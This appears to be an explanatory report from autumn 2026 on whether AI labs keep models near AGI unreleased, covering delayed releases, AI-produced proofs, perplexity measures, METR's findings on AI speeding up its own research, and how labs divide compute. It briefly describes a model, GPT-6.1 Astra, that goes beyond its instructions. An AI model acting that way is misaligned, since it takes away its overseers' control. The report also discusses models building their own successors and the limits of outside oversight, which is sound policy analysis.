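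The six-week delay to pretraining is evidence that a chip shortage was not the reason for the hold. If Anthropic had lacked only chips, it could have served its new models during those six weeks on the ones set aside for pretraining. It also moved dozens of people from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams to security, alignment and monitoring, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. A company struggling to run its models efficiently enough would probably have kept its inference engineers where they were.

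The limits on staff suggest the same, because a company short of chips might also limit staff use but would not need better monitoring before lifting the limits.

Outsiders cannot verify much of this. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches still believed that Anthropic had postponed something, because the company disclosed the delay to investors in its October share-sale prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. It also pointed out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The hold on some newer models therefore did not stop Anthropic from selling improved versions of its existing ones.

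### Why a lab might keep its best model for itself

A lab might also withhold a model because it can earn more by using the model than by selling access to it. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argues that this depends on how far ahead the lab is. A lab with a long lead can sell its model at a high price because customers have no comparable alternative. If several labs have equally good models, competition pushes the price down, and the labs make their money from products built on the models. A lab with a narrow lead may do best by keeping its strongest model and using it to build products that its rivals cannot match.

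Suppose a lab can sell a million tokens to another software company for $50, or use them in its own product and earn $200. If it is short of chips, it should use the tokens itself. With plenty of chips it could do both, but selling might help the other company build a competing product, so the lab could have good reason to hoard tokens even without a shortage.

Big Technology considered the scenario unlikely because keeping the best models private would probably destroy much of a lab's API revenue, a serious concern for companies about to sell shares. Altman rejected the idea in an interview, saying of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands."

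The companies' actions in 2026 mostly support him. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly. Anthropic released Fable 5 publicly just over a week after it filed confidentially to sell shares, when it had good reason to show investors new revenue. The need to raise money seems to have encouraged both companies to release models that year, though it might not always do so.

### Patel's case for forcing releases

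In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, expects the incentives to change. He argues that the gap between the best internal and public models will grow unless someone intervenes.

The public could fall further behind the labs even if the delay before release stayed the same. Mythos-class models reached the public about four months after Anthropic first had them. If progress doubled in speed, a four-month delay would leave the public as far behind as an eight-month delay does at the old speed. This may already be happening. According to Tech Trenches, METR estimated in November that abilities on well-specified tasks inside Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

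Patel also expects the delay to lengthen. To release a model, a lab has to build safeguards and interfaces, arrange secure access through cloud companies and deal with legal questions. It also has to train the model for things customers want but its own researchers don't need, such as making slides. All this takes effort away from building the next model. If new models start to replace white-collar workers, each release could also provoke the public and the government.

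Meanwhile, the benefits of releasing a model would shrink. Patel thinks a lab could earn much more by being first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than by selling a little more access to its current models. A lab that believed this would use its compute for research even if customers would pay well for that compute.

Patel's remedy builds on a proposal by Amodei, who wants labs to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Patel would bar labs from using a model to build a successor until the public had had access to that model for at least 90 days. A lab could take as long as it needed to make the model safe to release, and the public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research.

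If Fable 5 counted as the public version of Mythos, as Patel suggests, the rule would have barred Anthropic from using Mythos to help build a successor until 7 September 2026, about seven months after the company first had such a model. Anthropic's staff were in fact already using Mythos 5 heavily by August, including to produce data.

Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous when a lab uses it to build a more powerful one. He thinks a lab has to solve the problems of public release anyway before it can trust a model with that work. This is his reply to people who would say the best models are too dangerous to release.

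He is more convincing about GPT-6.1 Astra than about Mythos Preview. A model that goes beyond its instructions is a risk wherever it runs, and it might do the most damage inside the company that trains its successor. But the main fear about Mythos Preview was that criminals would use it, and a lab can largely avoid that risk by giving the model only to trusted staff. Making such a model safe for the public requires software that recognises harmful requests, but that software matters less when the users are the lab's own researchers.

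Patel's rule would also make a real shortage of compute worse for a lab. A lab with a model too expensive to serve could not keep it only for research. It would have to find a cheaper way to run the model, or offer it at a price few people could pay. Regulators would then have to decide whether a model that costs $9,000 an hour to use is really available to the public.

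## What is known of the unreleased models of autumn 2026

A rule like Patel's matters most if the models inside the labs are far ahead of the public ones. In autumn 2026 outsiders got unusually good evidence on this. OpenAI and Anthropic both published mathematics produced with unreleased models, OpenAI disclosed a measurement of its newest models, and METR saw test scores for Anthropic's unreleased ones. The unreleased models have helped produce mathematical results that no person had managed, but none of this evidence shows a system that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work.

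### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI's version includes an outside force on the fluid, which the institute's statement of the problem allows. HeadTopics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* reported in November that mathematicians thought the proof looked correct but had not fully vetted it.

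Specialists outside OpenAI were close to the same result, so the result alone doesn't show that OpenAI's model was far ahead of everyone else. On the day of OpenAI's announcement, two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, published their own work on how a smooth outside force can make solutions of some fluid equations break down. A dispute over credit followed. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher, Sébastien Bubeck, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory".

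On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the unreleased model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Many came with proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web. One manuscript contains a claimed proof of a case of the Hodge conjecture, which is also a Clay problem.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post OpenAI published on 22 November, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described how such results began. Staff had been testing the company's models on open problems for more than a year. After an upgrade to a better model, the solutions arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. By his account, staff chose the questions and the model did most of the mathematics.

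The manuscripts cover only solved problems, so they don't give a success rate. The 722 successes could have come from 1,000 attempted problems or from 100,000. When Epoch AI tested the public GPT-6 Astra on Erdős's conjectures, most of the money went on failed attempts, though the unreleased model may be much more reliable.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and an internal version of Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the problem on which Claude had made partial progress in August. He published a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines, but no proof that a person could read. The note mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke and apologised for it. The length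 of the Lean library is a poor guide to the length of the argument, because formal proofs can be many times longer than human ones. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) calls the ratio between them the de Bruijn factor.

Alpöge had been planning to attack the problem since he was a student. According to Hindustan Times, he started from the method Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an analogous result in an easier setting. Stepanov's method depends on counting how many times over a function equals zero at the same point. Calculus makes that possible in Stepanov's setting but not for whole numbers, so Alpöge looked for a substitute. He steered the work towards a chain of transformations called theta lifts, each of which does part of what the repeated zeros did in Stepanov's proof.

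Claude then worked out that the chain's length had to be about the square root of the size of the sum over primes that the proof has to bound, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Alpöge expects this step to astonish mathematicians. A timeline that he says Claude compiled shows that this stage took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" and that his own summary of those parts "might make zero sense".

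Lean can confirm that an argument proves a given statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis and not something easier. Members of the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, checked both the proof and the statement within a day. They had "full confidence" in the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two comparison tools matched Alpöge's statement to the definition already in Mathlib. Several independent programs accepted the proof, including two that have themselves been formally proved reliable.

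Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a log of the checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that all 175,187 modules passed and that the five main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Russian article *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that a few extra checks were still running on 22 November, but the completed ones had found no errors. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions, but not for every wider class.

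The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Martin Bridson, its president, called the announcement historic but said the institute had not decided whether to award the prize, because the rules date from "a pre-AI era". James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was "super excited" but noted that no human yet fully understood the proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since written a draft to help others follow it.

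Anthropic's shares had begun trading the day before the announcement, and Alpöge himself called the timing "horrible". Lean would reject a false proof regardless of any commercial motive, but such a motive could affect how Alpöge describes Claude's share of the work, for which his note is the main evidence.

The August result is better evidence than the November one of what Claude can do without expert guidance, because Claude reached it with little more than Sumner's encouragement. Anthropic says its mathematicians examined the findings, and that Claude worked with another employee to produce a Lean version, which passed a standard validation tool. The November result was far greater, but an expert had chosen the approach. The public record therefore contains no case in which Claude was given only the name of a famous problem and produced a full proof.

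### How far mathematics counts towards AGI

These models are exceptional at research mathematics, but that is much less than AGI, even on the scale that Morris and colleagues proposed, which requires at least median skill on most cognitive tasks. A person who proves a great theorem may be bad at running a company or teaching a class and still be intelligent. But AGI requires a wide range of abilities, and proving a theorem is evidence of deep ability in only one field.

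Mathematics also suits AI unusually well, because a lab can train a model by automatically rewarding every proof that passes the Lean check, but it has no such automatic check for a strategy to save a failing business.

The best reply is that neither company describes a model built only for mathematics. Claude writes software and does office work, and Pachocki attributes OpenAI's results to general progress in pretraining. If that progress improves everything at once, mathematics may be the first subject in which outsiders can see it. Pachocki's post offers a way to measure that progress.

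### Log-perplexity

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. To calculate its log-perplexity on text it hasn't seen, the tester takes the probability that it gave to each token that actually came next, then averages the negative logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here n is the number of tokens in the test text, and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities. Lower scores are better, and perfect prediction scores 0. Undoing the logarithm gives perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would make guessing just as hard.

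The test text is a snapshot of OpenAI's code that the company kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Microsoft then tested its MAI-2 Base model on the same code with OpenAI's permission. The table's last two columns convert the published scores, assuming they use natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
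|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 | 44% |
| OpenAI's model when the mathematics results began | about 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Pachocki's next window | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50–51% |

Small differences per token multiply across a text, so over 100 tokens the model at 0.76 would typically give the real text a probability about 3 million times higher than GPT-4 would.

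Pachocki links each level to new abilities. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could use step-by-step reasoning well. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what he calls transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. He expects more of them between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be and warns that "we may not be testing for them today".

His graph also includes an internal model beyond GPT-6.2. Zvi Mowshowitz found a huge improvement in the data from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the internal model. Pachocki attributes the rapid gains of 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in small part to automation, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

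OpenAI has a base model that predicts code better than its predecessors, and its chief scientist admits that the next such model could have abilities nobody has looked for. This is the most useful evidence the company has published for someone who suspects that a lab has AGI without knowing it, but nobody can tell from a prediction score whether any of those abilities exist.

### What the scores leave out

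The graph shows that a base model's score can fail to reflect large gains in capability. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 scored close to GPT-4, which was almost three years older. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, because OpenAI had improved its training after pretraining and taught it to reason. Pachocki also notes that reasoning at length makes a model much more capable but doesn't improve its log-perplexity.

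Some of the flat stretch may come from OpenAI's switch, with GPT-4o, to a new tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph doesn't correct for this. Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and the new one into 900. A model that predicts the whole file equally well would score 0.91 with the old tokenizer but 1.01 with the new one, because the same total is divided among fewer tokens. Later models would then look worse than they are, which could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. But it wouldn't explain the steep improvement in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

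Toby Ord is concerned that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, and adds that OpenAI admits its held-out data set is small. With a small set, some of the difference between two models could depend on which files OpenAI chose. Code is also only one kind of text, and a model that predicts code well may not have improved as much at understanding a legal dispute.

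Nobody knows the lowest possible score either, so it is unclear how much progress the model at 0.76 represents. Some choices in any text, such as the name of a variable in code, are partly unpredictable. If the lowest possible score were 0.6, GPT-4 would be 0.31 above it and the model at 0.76 only 0.16 above it, so that model would have removed about half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.3, the model would have removed only about a quarter.

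Comparisons between companies are harder still. Microsoft could compare its model directly because it used OpenAI's tokenizer and test data. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said MAI-2 Base was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. He suggested that other companies may need to report bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes, so that the choice of tokenizer doesn't affect the result. Google DeepMind researchers point out that a low score doesn't prove that a model's answers are accurate, according to PYMNTS.

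Pachocki's link between 0.76 and the mathematics is also open to doubt. OpenAI may have improved other things when it upgraded the model, and Mowshowitz asks how much of the gain would show up in perplexity. He still thinks the measure is useful and wants every lab to publish it. The measure is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining is improving quickly, but weak evidence of how close any of its models is to AGI.

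### Whether the models can do the labs' own research

A better test of a model's range is whether it can do the work that labs most want to automate, which is building new models. That work takes programming, experiments, planning and judgement about which ideas to test with scarce chips. A lab with an AGI and enough chips to run tens of thousands of copies would have strong reason to use it for all of this.

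On 30 November Amodei wrote that today's AI cannot yet build its own successor without human involvement, but may be able to in the near future (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). He was arguing for a legal limit on that kind of automation and had reason to make the danger sound close, so his statement that AI cannot yet do this is more believable. It doesn't rule out AGI by every definition, because the median professional couldn't build a frontier model either. But it does mean that Anthropic's people were still doing work that its best models could not.

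METR's report of 5 November is the most detailed outside account. Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic let METR's researchers interview staff and see internal data on training, compute and unreleased models. Those models included Model 2, whose training ended in July, and two successors, Models 3 and 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Model 4 finished training between September and October.

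METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The company's own index of benchmarks gave a similar factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause and estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration, though it called that number very uncertain. Peter Wildeford, an AI forecaster quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that the acceleration appears only when the internal models are included.

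The same report contains good evidence against a hidden AGI. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly used AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions were not yet the main source of progress, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Staff answering informal polls thought the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Even if they were right about some of their work, the rest could limit the overall speedup. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times faster and the rest no faster, the whole job would go only about twice as fast.

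METR's estimate may be too high or too low. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. But more automation could speed up progress beyond what the past year shows.

Other measures give similar results. Claude was "leading" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. People still supervised that work and led most of the rest. Earlier in the year, METR employee Kwa (2026) estimated that coding agents had more than doubled what each researcher could get done. He based this on the amount of code Anthropic merged per day, which was eight times as much as in 2021–2024, and assumed that the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues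 disagreed with his conclusion.

Anthropic's surveys of its own staff deserve less confidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were coarse, and earlier METR work had shown that people's answers to such surveys are badly calibrated.

Older tests with public models suggest the same. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two questions from unpublished machine-learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are too few for a firm conclusion, and the models at the labs have improved since July.

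OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a researcher a few days. People still set its priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human help. OpenAI expects to have a system that can do the work of an AI researcher by March 2028. That target would be strangely distant if OpenAI already had an AGI that could run at all.

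Even so, this evidence could soon be out of date. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of discoveries about pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could come as soon as 2027. METR saw no clear obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though its view changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic now bars a new frontier model from working on its successors for 14 days, except on safety research. A lab wouldn't need this rule if its models contributed little. Parekh notes that the wait is much shorter than the one Amodei wants in law.

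### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had suggested that GPT-6 Astra might be AGI, and the company said the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize, which ran the test, replied that it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI. It treats Astra's score with its standard software, rather than the near-perfect score with OpenAI's own features, as the fair comparison with other models. Gary Marcus rejected the AGI label.

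A perfect score would not settle the question, because people who are good at learning new games can lack most professional skills. Altman's view also seems to differ from Brockman's. In August, when OpenAI was already testing Astra, Altman said the company was "not quite" at AGI.

If Brockman is right, the public has had access to AGI since September, and nobody needs to look for it among unreleased models. If ARC Prize and Marcus are right, a hidden AGI would have to handle a wider range of tasks than Astra. OpenAI's mathematical results and Pachocki's graph show that the company probably has a stronger model, but not that the model has this wider range. The system that Altman expected by the end of the year might be the internal model on the graph or one of its successors, and outsiders can't determine which from log-perplexity.

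### What outsiders can inspect

METR had unusual access for its November report, but Anthropic could remove confidential information and removed most of what METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and would help other labs go faster. That may be true, but readers can't see much of the evidence and have to rely on METR's judgement.

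METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access and free tokens, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Its researchers disagreed among themselves about some of the findings. The report was about how fast Anthropic was improving, not whether Model 4 could do most skilled jobs, so a model could have crossed an AGI threshold without the report showing it.

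Anthropic made a separate arrangement in October that may reveal more. It gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, roughly what its own risk assessors have. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that the company gave up its right to block their publications. It can still ask them to remove customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR may tell the public that it has done so.

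Six people can only look at part of what a large company does. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Mowshowitz says the labs have not delivered everything that "employee-like access" implied, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Still, the six work in Anthropic's offices, so an AGI in wide use among its staff would be difficult to hide from them, though one known only to a small team would be easier to hide.

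These researchers also can't see what OpenAI or Google has. OpenAI has promised to have embedded evaluators too. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. In September, Google executive Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing "early signs" of AI improving itself, but METR's report on Anthropic can't show what he meant.

Anthropic's share-sale prospectus is also useful, because a false statement in it carries legal risk. Hiding a finished AGI from investors could be very expensive if a court later decided they should have been told. But the prospectus can leave out test results that a researcher would want, because it is written for people deciding whether to buy shares. Mowshowitz quotes its warning that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". He also thinks securities law may discourage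 Anthropic from publishing log-perplexity scores before its post-sale quiet period ends on 14 December.

Outsiders learn little more from legally required disclosures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The public can't obtain those summaries through a records request. The law covers severe harm, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so it doesn't require a developer to announce that a model has reached the skill of a median lawyer or engineer.

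Developers also write the assessments themselves. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic prepared a compliance document for SB 53 alongside its real safety policy, and he worries that a less careful company could satisfy the law without revealing much. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it required no disclosures in autumn 2026.

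## How labs divide compute between customers and research

Anthropic made its share-sale prospectus public on 26 October 2026. It has more information about the company's spending than about its unreleased models, and compute is the largest expense. The accounts therefore give a rough check on whether a lab that can't meet customer demand could still find the chips to run one new model.

### Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026

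In the six months to 30 June, Anthropic took in $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The company doesn't disclose how it decides what goes to customers and what goes to research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) approximates the split by subtracting the filed cost of serving paying customers and an estimate for free users from the total, then treating the rest as training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude.

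| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | Filed |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Filed |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Filed, as "cost of revenue" |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Estimate |
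| Paying customers' share of compute, at most | 44% | 27% | Calculated from filed figures |

The 27 per cent is an upper limit, presumably because the cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute. It also leaves out free users. Adding the highest estimate for free users brings the share of the bill from people outside the company to at most 34 per cent, which leaves at least 66 per cent for Anthropic itself.

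Anthropic's compute bill grew by $6.6 billion between the two periods. By the same estimates, about 70 per cent of the increase went to training, research and internal use, and about 20 per cent to paying customers. Anthropic evidently kept some compute that customers would have paid for, since it says in the filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute".

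These figures measure money, and chips vary in price, so the split of computing capacity could be somewhat different. Besides experiments, the $5.93 billion covers the agents that Anthropic's staff run all day and the staff's heavy use of Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. If Anthropic's staff were using a secret model, the cost of running it would be in this part of the accounts.

### The shortage of 2026

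Anthropic filed its third-quarter results on 2 November. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026) reports that the company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, more than in the first half of the year. The table combines this figure with quarterly revenue from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) and the second-quarter compute bill from UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

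| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.41 |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

Between the first and second quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose almost two and a half times while its compute bill rose by about two-thirds. The company buys most of its capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so it could not order more from its long-term suppliers when customers arrived faster than planned. The shortage that spring led to outages and rationing for users of AI services.

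A lab can also rent chips at short notice, but it pays more for them. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, and described it as significantly more expensive than capacity under its multi-year agreements. This spending was the main reason it went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million.

Because of the higher price, Anthropic's capacity grew less than its bill. Suppose short-term chips cost twice as much as long-term ones. The $5 billion would then have bought what $2.5 billion buys under a long contract, and the whole quarter's capacity would have cost $7.4 billion at long-term prices. If Anthropic rented no short-term chips in the second quarter, its capacity would have grown by about a third, while its bill grew by three-quarters.

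Chips may not have been the only thing limiting sales. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported the slowdown that the table shows. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled that quarter because its models had become less attractive compared with OpenAI's. Understanding AI (2026) says demand for Anthropic's products, including its programming tool Claude Code, may be nearing saturation. A company about to sell shares also has an incentive to tell investors that it has more customers than it can serve, rather than that demand is weak.

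Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid a premium for $5 billion of extra compute if it had spare chips, and it expects to use more short-term compute soon. The filing's total doesn't separate customer use of the extra chips from research use, so Anthropic's own research could have contributed to the shortage.

The personal agents of November 2026 are also costly to run, and they can keep working while their owners do something else. An agent that wrote 50 tokens a second day and night would produce 130 million tokens in a 30-day month, or about $6,500 of output at $50 per million. A company therefore can't offer unlimited use of such an agent for $200 a month.

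### Room for one new model

Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reports that the company assigns capacity to wherever it is most productive. In a sense, customers, researchers and a newly trained model all compete for the same full pool of chips, but one model used inside the company needs only a very small part of it.

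One per cent of the estimated $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use is about $59 million over six months. The table converts that into tokens at the prices Anthropic charged for Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, and at ten times the Mythos Preview price for a hypothetical model. Each research run in the table is 31 million tokens, the size of the effort in which Claude improved the result on the Riemann zeros.

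| Price per million tokens written | Tokens for $59 million | Streams running day and night | Research runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 1.2 trillion | 1,500 | 38,000 |
| $125 | 470 billion | 600 | 15,000 |
| $1,250 | 47 billion | 60 | 1,500 |

The table leaves out the cost of the text a model reads, which can be large for agents. But it also uses retail prices, which are higher than Anthropic's own costs. Serving models cost about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of the year. If the new model's margin were typical, the same $59 million would buy nearly seven times as much.

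Anthropic could have tested the model thoroughly with 1 per cent of its research compute, but offering it to every customer would have taken far more. Suppose the model needed five times as much compute per token as the ones customers already used, and they all switched to it without changing their usage. The cost of serving them in the first half of 2026 would have risen from $2.38 billion to $11.9 billion. That is more than Anthropic's entire compute bill, so the company could not have done it even if it had stopped all research.

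Using that 1 per cent would still delay some other experiment, but a lab could put a promising new model ahead of its least important work.

If a system needed 1,000 streams to do one person's work, 1 per cent of the research share would pay for only one or two such workers at $50 per million tokens, or about ten at Anthropic's own costs. Ten would be enough for a test, but to use the system as a large part of its research staff, Anthropic would have to give up far more of its other research. Running about 1,000 of these workers would take the whole $5.93 billion, even at Anthropic's own costs, and leave no money for other research.

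### What OpenAI gives up

OpenAI has not published accounts like Anthropic's. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, roughly $5 billion of it on research and training and $2 billion on running models for users. Most of the research spending went on experiments and other development work rather than the final training runs of released models. The research share in 2024, about 70 per cent, is close to Anthropic's in the first half of 2026.

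The newer figures for OpenAI are much less detailed. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites leaked accounts for 2025 that show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. The writer Ed Zitron reported the accounts and the Financial Times verified them. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest supplier of compute, but OpenAI also shared revenue with it, so the payments are only a rough guide to OpenAI's spending on compute. They also don't separate serving customers from research.

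OpenAI's costs were 2.6 times its revenue that year, and such losses were not unusual for the industry. Anthropic's operating expenses were $12.65 billion, about 2.75 times its revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026).

OpenAI's product decisions are more informative than these accounts. In 2026 it closed Sora, its video generator, to free chips for other work. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, has spoken of other projects it shelved. Closing Sora went further than the trade-offs Altman described during the GPT-5 crunch of 2025, because people were already using the product.

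OpenAI's closure of Sora is no better evidence that it needed chips for a secret AGI than that it needed them to serve more ChatGPT users or train an ordinary successor model. A company might close a product for any of these reasons. The closure is better evidence that OpenAI can find chips when it wants them. A lab that can close a whole product to free up capacity can probably find enough to run a model it believes to be AGI.

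### Why chips are hard to move

A lab can move some of the chips in its pool between serving customers and research within hours, but it can hardly move others at all.

Contracts fix a lab's total compute long before the lab knows how much it will need. Anthropic has committed to paying Amazon at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, and Google at least $114.5 billion between April 2026 and July 2033, according to Tom's Hardware. It owes both minimums whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic can still reassign the chips to a different team, but it can't easily reduce the total when demand falls. The total is also hard to increase quickly, because new capacity depends on data centres, power connections and chip deliveries.

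Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. Engineers have to adapt software to each type, and a program that runs quickly on one may run slowly on another. Anthropic reduces this problem with its own coordination software, which spreads work across the chips. A smaller lab without such software might have idle chips of one type while its researchers wait for another.

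Training a large model also has stricter hardware requirements than serving one. The chips in a training run constantly exchange results and have to work in step, so they need very fast connections. A lab can serve customers from scattered groups of chips, but it can't easily combine those groups into one training cluster. Moving chips from training to serving is easier but still disruptive. If a lab takes a tenth of the chips out of a training run, it may have to save its progress, stop the whole run and resume with a new arrangement. Labs therefore have good reason to reserve a cluster for training for months, even when customers are waiting.

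Demand also changes during the day. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) describes how Anthropic handled this at Project Rainier, an Amazon site with a million Trainium 2 chips across three US states. Most of the chips ran Claude for users. In the evening Anthropic used some of them for training, then paused those runs during the day when users returned.

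Suppose a lab needs 100,000 chips to serve customers for 12 hours during the day and only 50,000 for the 12 hours at night. It has to own or rent all 100,000, so half of them are free at night, which is equivalent to 25,000 extra chips full-time. The lab could do a lot of the testing of a secret model at night, because most test tasks can wait until evening and each can run on a small group of chips. A large training run is harder to fit into those hours.

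At Rainier in October 2025, Anthropic moved chips from training to serving customers every day. This is some evidence against the objection that research teams have their own compute budgets, which a surge in customer demand can't reduce. But it covers only one site at one time, and Anthropic could still have protected its main training clusters.

### Whether customers starve research

When a lab has a fixed number of chips, the more it uses to serve customers, the fewer it has for experiments. A lab with a very popular product might therefore make slower research progress than one with the same hardware but few customers. This matters more if each new model helps to build the next, because a delay now would also delay later models.

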